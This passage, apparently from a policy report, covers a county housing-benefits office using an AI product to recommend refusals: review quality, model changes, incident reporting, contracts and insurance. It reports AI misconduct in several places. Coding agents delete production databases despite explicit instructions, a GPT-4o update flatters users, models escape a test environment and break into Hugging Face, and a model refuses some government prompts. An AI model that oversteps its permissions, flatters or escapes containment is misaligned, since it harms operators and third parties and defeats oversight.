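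Cigna sent one patient, himself a physician, a letter calling his $350 blood test "not medically necessary". The doctor who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer who read the patient's records found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple matching software, not AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. It says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims. Matching codes may be a sensible way to handle such claims. But if that is all that happens, Cigna would be more honest to write that the codes didn't match than to send a letter with a doctor's signature.

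Cigna also put pressure on slower reviews, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Debby Day, a medical director, checked denials that nurses had recommended. In one case, she found that a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was to the hip. A company dashboard listed a "handle time" of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Cigna described this as an average, but Day understood it as a maximum. In 2020, Cigna put her on a performance plan that required her to raise her productivity score or risk dismissal. She repeatedly asked how Cigna measured the quality of decisions.

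Cigna says that it doesn't let its doctors "rubber stamp" denials, that it doesn't tie their pay to handle times, and that the plan was meant to help Day meet basic standards. Whichever account is right, a reviewer has a reason to agree quickly if she knows that her employer counts the cases she completes but not the mistakes she makes.

### Checking the reviewers

Short review times are the easiest warning sign to find, because most systems record when someone opened and signed a file. These records can prove that a review was too short, but a reviewer who had a file open for ten minutes may have spent nine of them looking at another window.

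An override rate near zero is another sign. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment in debt cases at the Los Angeles court, where staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Unaided law students, who had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, rejected 73% of cases with such defects. That figure rests on only 11 reviews, and the students knew they were in a study, but it suggests that the defects were detectable.

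A higher override rate isn't automatically better. Let *w* be the share of recommended refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overrule by mistake:

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

If 9.4% of the product's recommendations are wrong (*w*), as in the county, and caseworkers overrule 40% of the wrong ones (*c*) and 2% of the right ones (*f*), they overrule 5.6% of all recommendations. A manager who assumed that every override was right would conclude that caseworkers catch 59% of the mistakes rather than 40%. The county can avoid this error by having a second caseworker decide a sample of files again, including some in which the first caseworker agreed with the product.

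Appeals are a poor substitute for human review that can change a decision. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so a reviewer could make many mistakes before appeals revealed them.

The most direct check is to plant known errors in the caseworkers' normal workload. The county already has suitable files from its local test. If the product wrongly recommended refusing 4% of the 1,475 eligible applications in the sample, the office has 59 real mistakes to use. It can disguise them as new applications and make sure that no letters go out. If caseworkers catch 24 of the 59, their catch rate is about 41%, give or take 12 or 13 percentage points.

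Caseworkers should know that the office plants files, but not which ones. There are too few results to rank individuals, and a caseworker who fears punishment for a missed error may start overruling anything doubtful. The office can learn more by comparing review conditions, such as two minutes per file versus ten, or the product's summary versus the original documents.

### The moral crumple zone

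If one of the 840 tenants loses her home and the local newspaper obtains the refusal letter, the caseworker named on it is the obvious person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who barely controlled the technological system takes the blame, which protects the system rather than a person.

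One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

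Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that attention stayed on them rather than on the people who had designed the control room, cut corners on maintenance and failed to enforce the rules.

The opposing view is that professionals must check what they sign. A tenant can't inspect the product, and she takes the signature to mean somebody looked at her case. If caseworkers could excuse a decision by saying the system recommended it, they would have less reason to check. Maryland's insurance regulator took a similar position on PxDx. State law requires medical directors to evaluate cases objectively and flexibly, and the regulator told ProPublica that this would be difficult for a director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

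Which view is right depends on what the caseworker could have done. If she had ten minutes and the bank statement but signed without opening it, she failed at her job, and calling her a crumple zone would be too generous. If she had two minutes and her screen showed last year's rent limit as current, she had almost no chance of catching the mistake. In that case, the manager who allowed only two minutes and the policy manager who was supposed to check the rent limits answer for the refusal.

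Caseworkers who don't have time to check still have a duty to say so. Day told her managers and then human resources, but the pressure to work faster continued. The county can't expect every caseworker to take that risk, so it needs to let them report an impossible workload without going through the person who set it.

Reviewers miss some mistakes even in good conditions. The trained physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed faulty advice, so the county can expect conscientious caseworkers to do the same. When the head of benefits approves the review, she accepts the wrongful refusals that caseworkers miss as residual risk. If she approved it on the assumption that caseworkers catch 40% of the mistakes, and the planted files show that they catch 15%, the county is refusing 1,190 eligible tenants instead of 840. That is more than it refused without the product,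 so she has to improve the review or stop the product from recommending refusals.

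## Tracking model changes and handling failures

The head of benefits approved a particular combination of model, instructions, rent tables and safeguards, and all her test results are for that combination. A few months later, her caseworkers may be using a different one, even though nobody at the county decided to change it.

### How an approved system changes

Retirement is the easiest model change to anticipate. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that this was too short, and seems to be right under the company's published minimum. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice,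 according to its *Model deprecations*, after which requests to the model fail. Both companies send the notice to the vendor. The county's local test took three months, so the county couldn't repeat the whole test in 60 days even if the vendor passed on the notice immediately.

Safeguards can change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a message about the switch. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

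Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see, for requests about building advanced AI models. The model still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less useful. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how researchers found the paragraph about this safeguard in a 319-page system card and accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It had estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. If a hidden safeguard weakened answers on the same share of the county's 50,000 housing applications a year, it would affect about 15 of them, and a test on 1,475 files would more likely than not include no affected applications.

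On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a stricter classifier that also flagged more harmless programming requests. It later made Opus 5 the substitute for blocked biology questions. A benefits office using Fable 5 would rarely trigger any of these classifiers, but it would have lost access to the model for 19 days.

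Behaviour can also get worse when the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the default amount of reasoning to speed up replies. A bug in another update made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction told it to keep its answers short. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A broader test later showed that the instruction about length had lowered scores by 3%. Meanwhile, one customer, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, had documented the decline from 6,852 session files, as *Mystery solved* reports. None of the three changes affected vendors that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), but a vendor can easily make the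 same kind of mistake in its own instructions.

An older case shows that an update can pass its tests and still be bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The tests had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday and began to reverse it on the Monday. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. In a benefits office, such a model might agree with any caseworker who suspected that a tenant earned too much.

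Products can also gain new capabilities. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI made outbound phone calls available to all organisations using its Live API, according to its *Changelog*. If the vendor built this into the benefits product, a tool that the county had approved for writing recommendations could start phoning tenants.

### An agent with too much access

New permissions matter most for agents, which carry out tasks themselves. PocketOS, a start-up that makes car rental software, used the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the hosting company, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

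Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, expected suppliers to say the company should have used a better model. Futurism quoted him as answering that PocketOS had used the best model on the market and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Jake Cooper, the chief executive of the supplier Railway, stepped in publicly and helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

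Replit, which sells a similar agent, had a similar failure in July 2025. While the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent, it deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval (Fortune (2025)). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

Crane and Lemkin both stressed that the agent had ignored instructions, while Masad's remedy was to limit what the agent could access. Both explanations can be true, but Masad's is more useful to an institution because even if a model ignores a written rule, it can't delete a database that it has no permission to change. The benefits product should be able to read case files but not change them, and the backups should require a password that the product doesn't have.

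The PocketOS agent also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked. These confessions are more model output and may be wrong, so an investigator should rely on the permissions and the record of requests.

### Fixed versions, retests and an off switch

The county can ask its vendor to use a dated version of the model, which the developer does not change before retiring it. Fixing the model version deals with only some of the possible changes, so the vendor can also number each version of its own instructions, settings and rent tables, and release a new one only after the head of benefits approves it.

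| Change | Does a fixed model version prevent it? | What the county can do |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the model | Yes, until retirement | Retest before switching |
| Retirement | No | Start the retest as soon as the notice arrives |
| New safeguard around the model | Not necessarily | Record which model answered each request |
| New instructions or settings | No | Number them and retest |
| New tool permission | No | Open a new decision record |
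| Sudden suspension | No | Decide applications by hand |

Retesting takes very little work compared with the original test because the county's caseworkers have already worked out the right answers for 1,475 eligible applications. The county can run these applications through a new version and compare the results with the old version's, file by file, which is more sensitive than comparing two error rates.

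Suppose the old version wrongly recommends refusing 59 of these tenants. The new version gets 10 of the 59 right but makes 30 new mistakes, for a total of 79. The versions disagree on only 40 files, and if they were equally good, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would come up about twice in a thousand tries. The overall error rates are less informative. They are 4% and 5.4%, each with a margin of about one point, so the difference between them could look like chance. A model may also answer the same file differently on different days, but that can't easily explain the split, because it should help and hurt about equally. Over a year, the update would produce about 475 additional wrongful recommendations.

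The county should keep the correct answers from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the product to fit them. It should also replace old test files as the rules and tenants change, and be able to run the test without the developer's tools, which may be discontinued. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard.

The head of benefits can stop the product the same day, but stopping it helps only if the office can work without it. During a suspension as long as Fable 5's, the county would receive about 2,600 applications. At 15 minutes each, they would take 650 hours, which is full-time work for roughly six people. The county needs to know who those six are, and they need recent practice at deciding files from scratch. Switching automatically to another model can replace these staff only if the county has tested that model too.

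### What appeals do not show

The developer sees traffic from all its customers, so it may notice a sudden jump in failed requests that would look like chance in any one county. But it rarely learns what happened to the people affected. The county knows who was refused and who won an appeal, while the vendor has the recommendations and perhaps the caseworkers' overrides.

The county sees fewer of its own errors than it appears to. If one in ten of the 840 eligible tenants whom the office wrongly refuses each year appeals, appeals will reveal 84 of those errors and miss the other 756.

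The county can't estimate wrongful refusals by multiplying its successful appeals by ten, because it doesn't know what share of wrongly refused tenants appeal. If half of them appealed, 84 successful appeals would mean only 168 wrongful refusals. The trend can also mislead. Suppose an update makes the product's mistakes harder to spot, so that caseworkers catch only 15% of them instead of 40%, and wrongful refusals rise to 1,190. If the new refusal letters also discourage appeals, and only 7% of wrongly refused tenants appeal, the county will see about 83 successful appeals and conclude that nothing has changed.

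A random sample of refusals avoids this problem. If caseworkers overrule only wrong recommendations, the office refuses 14,340 applications a year, and 5.9% of those refusals are wrong. Deciding 100 refused applications again each month would take about 25 hours and turn up around six mistakes, which the office could correct straight away. After a year, the county would know its rate of wrongful refusals to within about 1.3 percentage points. Appeals are still worth reading, because a tenant often explains what the office got wrong.

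### Reconstructing one decision

When a tenant appeals, the county has to explain the refusal, but other companies hold much of the evidence. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes this as a gap between legal responsibility and technical reality. Businesses that connect an AI service to their own systems often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system looked up, or the settings and later processing that shaped the result. Without these records, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a contested decision.

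For the benefit office, a complete record of one refusal would include the following.

| Record | Question it settles | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Every document received, with the time, and any that failed to open | Did the product see the bank statement? | County and vendor |
| Model version, and whether another model answered instead | Which model was it? | Vendor and developer |
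| Instructions and settings | What did the vendor tell the model to do? | Vendor |
| Rules and data looked up, with their dates | Which rent limits did it use? | Vendor |
| The full output, and any processing after it | Did the model recommend refusal, or did a later rule? | Vendor |
| What the caseworker saw, opened and changed | Could she have caught the mistake? | County, sometimes vendor |
| The letter, and any appeal | What did the tenant learn, and when? | County |

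The vendor holds most of what the county needs, so the county has to secure access in the contract. It can't rely on the developer's copy, because Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5 and models at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and a tenant may well appeal later than that. Running the application again can't replace a record, because the model may have been retired or may answer differently. The county should therefore keep the records for as long as a tenant can appeal or sue. But the logs will contain thousands of people's bank statements, which the county will have to protect.

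Even a perfect log won't explain why the model weighed the evidence as it did. This matters less in an appeal, because the tribunal needs to know whether the refusal was right under the housing rules, and the caseworker should be able to justify it under those rules without mentioning the model. If she can offer only the product's recommendation, the county has no good justification, however complete its records are. The logs are more useful for finding out what went wrong and who else was affected.

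### Responding to a failure

Suppose the new rent limits took effect on 1 April but the vendor never loaded them. On 1 June a caseworker notices last year's limit on her screen.

The head of benefits first stops the product from recommending refusals. Before the vendor fixes anything, the county saves the logs and a copy of the configuration, because loading the correct limits could erase the evidence of the wrong ones. Similarly, under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident involving a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

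The county then has to find everyone affected, including those who never complained. It refused about 2,390 applications in April and May. If the log shows which limits the product used, the office can review only the files of tenants whose rent lies between the old and new limits. If there are 120 of them, this would take 30 hours. Without that log entry, the office would have to review all 2,390 files, which would take about 600 hours.

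The office should correct those decisions itself and pay what it owes from the original date, rather than invite 120 people to appeal. If only one in ten appealed, 108 would get nothing. The letter to each tenant should explain in plain words what went wrong, that the office used an AI product, and how to claim for further losses such as late fees or an eviction. The office should also tell the vendor, which may have forgotten other counties' limits too.

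Tracing the cause takes longer. "An engineer forgot" is true but doesn't explain why nobody noticed for two months. The county's decision record made the policy manager responsible for checking the limits every April, so investigators have to find out whether that check took place and whether the manager could see which limits the product was using. Afterwards, the county can add a few applications near the new limits to its retest set, so that the same mistake will show up next April. The head of benefits should see the retest results before she lets the product recommend refusals again.

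### Which failures must be reported

US laws on advanced AI models don't require anyone to report such a failure to a regulator, though the county may assume they do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses of SB 53's catastrophe threshold. The fourth category covers a model deceiving its developer.

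The EU has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The deadlines given below for general-purpose models come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
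| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

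Even dramatic incidents may fall outside the American definition. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably did not require a report, because the harm was limited and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. They object that a developer would often have to investigate an incident to find out whether it must report it, although reporting is meant to produce that information. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the incident to the public, and it also told the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future ones may not be. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reports that the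 EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that there are doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Even if 840 households in the benefit office's caseload lost their benefit, none of the three state laws would require a report about outdated rent limits, a missing bank statement that the product doesn't mention, a higher error rate for self-employed tenants, or caseworkers who sign after two minutes. The reporting duty in these laws also doesn't apply to the county, because it isn't a developer.

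The position might be different for an office in the EU, where the definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). A product that refused more people of one ethnic origin could therefore qualify. Draft European Commission guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton, but they must also lead to one of the listed harms. A mistake about rent limits that affected everyone alike probably wouldn't cause one, and self-employed tenants are not usually a protected group. The provider also depends on the institution to tell it about patterns that appear only in the outcomes.

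These offices have time to prepare, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. Article 73 applies from August 2026, but it probably has little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system also apply.

Until a law requires more, the American county has to decide for itself whom to tell. It can report each failure to its elected council and publish the number of decisions it corrected. It can also write directly to other counties that use the product, which may be the quickest way to alert them to check their own rent limits.

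## Dividing losses by contract and insurance

Once the county has found the tenants it wrongly refused, they will seek compensation from it because it signed the refusals. How much of the cost the county can pass on depends on its contract with the vendor and on what the vendor can recover from the developer. Insurance may cover part of the rest.

### What developers promise their customers

The county has no contract with the developer, but the vendor does. A vendor has little reason to promise its customers much more than the developer promises the vendor, so the developer's standard terms are a good guide to what the county can expect from the vendor.

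Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also warn its users to check factual statements independently. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate or complete, so it hasn't broken any promise about accuracy if the model misreads a tenant's income.

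OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar, except that OpenAI warrants that its services will work in all material respects as its documentation describes. This warranty could help a vendor if the model can't open a file type that the documentation lists, but it would help much less if the model opens the file and gets the income wrong. OpenAI revised the agreement effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. Its automated summary indicates that the revised agreement keeps the limits on what a customer can recover.

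| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Most that either side owes the other | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's unpaid bills |
| Indirect losses, such as lost revenue | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Claims the developer defends the customer against | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
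| Claims the customer defends the developer against | Those about the customer's data, or about uses that break the usage policy | Those about the customer's applications or content, or about uses that break the agreement |

Google also caps its liability for the Gemini API at 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap*. ConductAtlas found caps in the terms of 284 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The count covers only published terms, and large customers may have negotiated better ones privately.

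The last two rows of the table cover indemnities, which are promises to defend someone against another person's claim and to pay if the claim succeeds. Google Cloud also offers one for intellectual property, covering both the data it used for training and the output. These promises matter to a publisher worried about copyright, but a tenant who lost her housing benefit isn't making a copyright claim. Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude copyright claims to the extent that they arise from combining the model with other companies' technology, as a benefits product does.

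The indemnities can also work against the vendor. If a tenant sued OpenAI after being refused, the vendor might have to defend OpenAI, because the claim concerns the vendor's application. The cap normally limits what the vendor can recover for a bad recommendation to a year's fees, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, so it doesn't limit what the vendor may owe OpenAI. Local law can change this. Colorado, for example, bans certain indemnities.

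Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses from suspending its service. During a suspension as long as Fable 5's, the 650 hours of extra casework would cost the county $32,500 at $50 an hour, and the vendor could not recover that money from Anthropic. Either side can end the contract without giving a reason, and Anthropic has to give only 30 days' notice.

### Conditions for high-stakes uses

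Developers attach further conditions to uses that can seriously affect people. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but clinicians must use their own judgement and not rely "primarily or solely" on the output. Customers also remain responsible for financial decisions and for whatever OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, so a customer whose agent deleted a database would find it hard to blame OpenAI under these terms. Customers must supervise an agent according to the task and its possible consequences.

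The clause that matters most to the benefit office, in OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, which include housing and essential government services. The county's caseworkers review every refusal. But if they signed refusals as fast as Cigna's doctors signed denials, at 1.2 seconds each, OpenAI could argue that nobody had reviewed them. The vendor would then be in breach of the policy and might have to indemnify OpenAI for that reason too.

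In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its restrictions to bar customers from using AI agents for "high-risk activities", according to ConductAtlas. Google's cloud terms have long used that phrase for activities where a failure could kill or injure someone or damage property or the environment. The restriction could therefore cover a hospital's use of agents, but probably not a benefits office's.

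### What the county would have to pay

Suppose each of the 840 wrongful refusals costs the county $3,000, half for three months of unpaid benefit at $500 a month and half for compensation and extra work. The total is $2.52 million. The county pays the vendor $400,000 a year, and the vendor has capped its liability at 12 months' fees. Even if the vendor was wholly at fault, the county bears at least $2.12 million of the loss.

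If the fault was in the model, the vendor can try to recover its share from the developer. Suppose the vendor serves forty similar counties and pays the developer $1.6 million a year in total. If the same fault affects all forty, the vendor can recover at most $40,000 per county.

| Party | Most it bears of one county's loss | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $40,000 | 1.6% |
| Vendor | $360,000 | 14.3% |
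| County | $2,120,000 | 84.1% |

This is close to the best outcome the county can expect. The county would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise. The vendor could reply that the county's test had revealed a 4% error rate and that a caseworker had signed every refusal. It could also argue that payments to tenants are indirect losses, which the contract excludes. It would certainly point out that $1.26 million of the total is benefits that the county owed its tenants anyway.

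A cap based on past fees is also lowest when the product is new and mistakes are most likely. If the county had started paying in monthly instalments in February, it would have paid only about $67,000 by 1 April, when the vendor failed to load the new rent limits. At $3,000 for each of the 120 affected tenants, the failure would cost $360,000, which would exceed the cap in April but not a year later.

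The county could ask for a higher cap, but a cap of three times the annual fee would still leave it with $1.32 million in uncovered losses, and recovering everything would take a cap of 6.3 times the fee. It would gain more from better review. If caseworkers caught 80% of the product's mistakes instead of 40%, wrongful refusals would fall from 840 to 280. That would save $1.68 million, more than four times what the county could recover from the vendor under the current cap.

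The county may still do better with the product than without it. Without it, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 1,050 eligible tenants, which would cost the county $3.15 million, and no vendor would share that cost. But if caseworkers catch only 15% of the product's mistakes, the county pays $3.57 million and recovers at most $400,000. Its net loss is then at least $3.17 million, slightly more than without the product.

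### Clauses worth asking for

No realistic cap would cover the loss, so the county should put most of its bargaining effort into clauses that help it prevent or trace failures.

| Clause | What the county would use it for |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | Seeing the vendor's error rates on benefits files, with the method and the results for self-employed tenants |
| Notice of changes | Running its 1,475 test files before a new model, instruction or rent table goes live |
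| Logs | Showing a tribunal which documents and limits the product used |
| Audit | Checking the vendor's answers, or sending an outside assessor to do so |
| Help with investigations | Getting the vendor's engineers to explain a failure within days and preserve the evidence |
| Exit | Taking its records along in a usable format, with enough time to switch |

Standard terms provide only a small part of what is needed. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request an independent auditor's reports once a year, but those reports are about security. OpenAI also promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. A vendor would have trouble testing the update in that time, let alone notifying forty counties. An update that causes more tenants to be wrongly refused may not count as reduced functionality.

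Public buyers can base these clauses on existing models. In March 2025, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set of model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary and leave out liability and payment, so a buyer that uses them still has to negotiate the liability cap. They would help the county find out what went wrong, but they wouldn't help it recover its $2.12 million.

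In memorandum M-25-22, a companion to M-25-21, the US OMB tells federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system, protect them from vendor lock-in, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Vendors should also notify an agency before adding new AI features. California requires companies bidding for state contracts to disclose generative AI on a standard form, which would at least prevent a state department from buying it unknowingly. Counties can copy the wording of both sets of rules, though neither binds them.

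Whether a vendor accepts such wording depends largely on how much it needs the customer. Federal agencies are large enough that Anthropic and OpenAI have adapted their terms for purchases through the General Services Administration, which negotiates for the government. A county that spends $400,000 a year has no such influence over a developer. The county matters more to the vendor, especially before the contract is signed, and the vendor can agree to many terms without the developer's permission because it controls its own instructions, its rent tables and most of the logs. But the vendor can't promise six months' notice of a model's retirement if the developer gives only 60 days.

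Counties can also negotiate together. The vendor's forty customers together pay it $16 million a year, and it would find it much harder to refuse a clause that all of them requested. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through some of the General Services Administration's contracts, although the county would have to check which terms it would get.

### Which insurance might pay

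Ordinary insurance policies are a poor fit for wrongful refusals. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. A tenant who loses $500 a month has suffered neither, so the policy would probably not pay even if a caseworker had made the mistake without software. Cyber insurance would help if somebody stole the tenants' bank statements, but not if the product misread them. The most promising policy is errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in the service itself. Public bodies often buy a version of it for their officials.

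Even this policy may pay little. Insurers usually don't cover money the policyholder owed anyway, which would exclude the $1.26 million in unpaid benefit. The rest is 840 claims of $1,500 each. If the county must bear the first $25,000 of every claim, it recovers nothing. If the policy treats all 840 as a single claim because they have a common cause, the county could recover up to $1,235,000. Before the product goes live, the head of benefits should therefore find out how the policy defines related claims.

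Insurers have also started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Such policies seldom covered the losses of refused tenants, so the exclusions make little difference to them, but they could matter a great deal to an institution whose chatbot gives advice that injures someone. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for errors-and-omissions and other policies, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI. The county could lose its best source of cover if its policy included that exclusion, even though a caseworker had signed every refusal.

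Specialised AI insurance fills only part of this gap. Since 2025, Armilla has sold policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if the county's product passed its test with an error rate of 4% and later reached 8%. If the rate stayed at 4%, the county would have no claim for the 840 refusals, because the product would be performing as expected. An insurer would also want test results before setting a price, so an institution that hasn't tested its system may find this insurance expensive or unavailable.

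The county should also ask what insurance the vendor has. If one fault affected all forty counties and each claimed $400,000, the vendor would owe $16 million, its entire annual income from them, and could go bankrupt. Insurance would help it pay. But liability insurance covers only what the vendor legally owes, so if the vendor's liability to each county is capped at $400,000, it owes no more than that even with $50 million of cover.

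### Who decides how a customer may use a model

A usage policy protects people whom a customer might harm, but it also restricts the customer, who may object that a supplier should not forbid lawful uses. In 2026 this objection led to a conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI service contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous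 warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It didn't believe Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

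The department held that the military decides how to fight within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting a role in operational decisions, and later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the department, arguing that a military can't plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

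Anthropic publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under laws meant to keep saboteurs and other security threats out of government systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure, although the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,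 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

The evidence before Lin partly answers that concern. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once the department was running a model, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. But a model can also refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The department used a special version with no safeguard that could block a request, so the CDC's experience is weak evidence about a battlefield, but it does show why a public body would want to test a model for refusals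 before depending on it.

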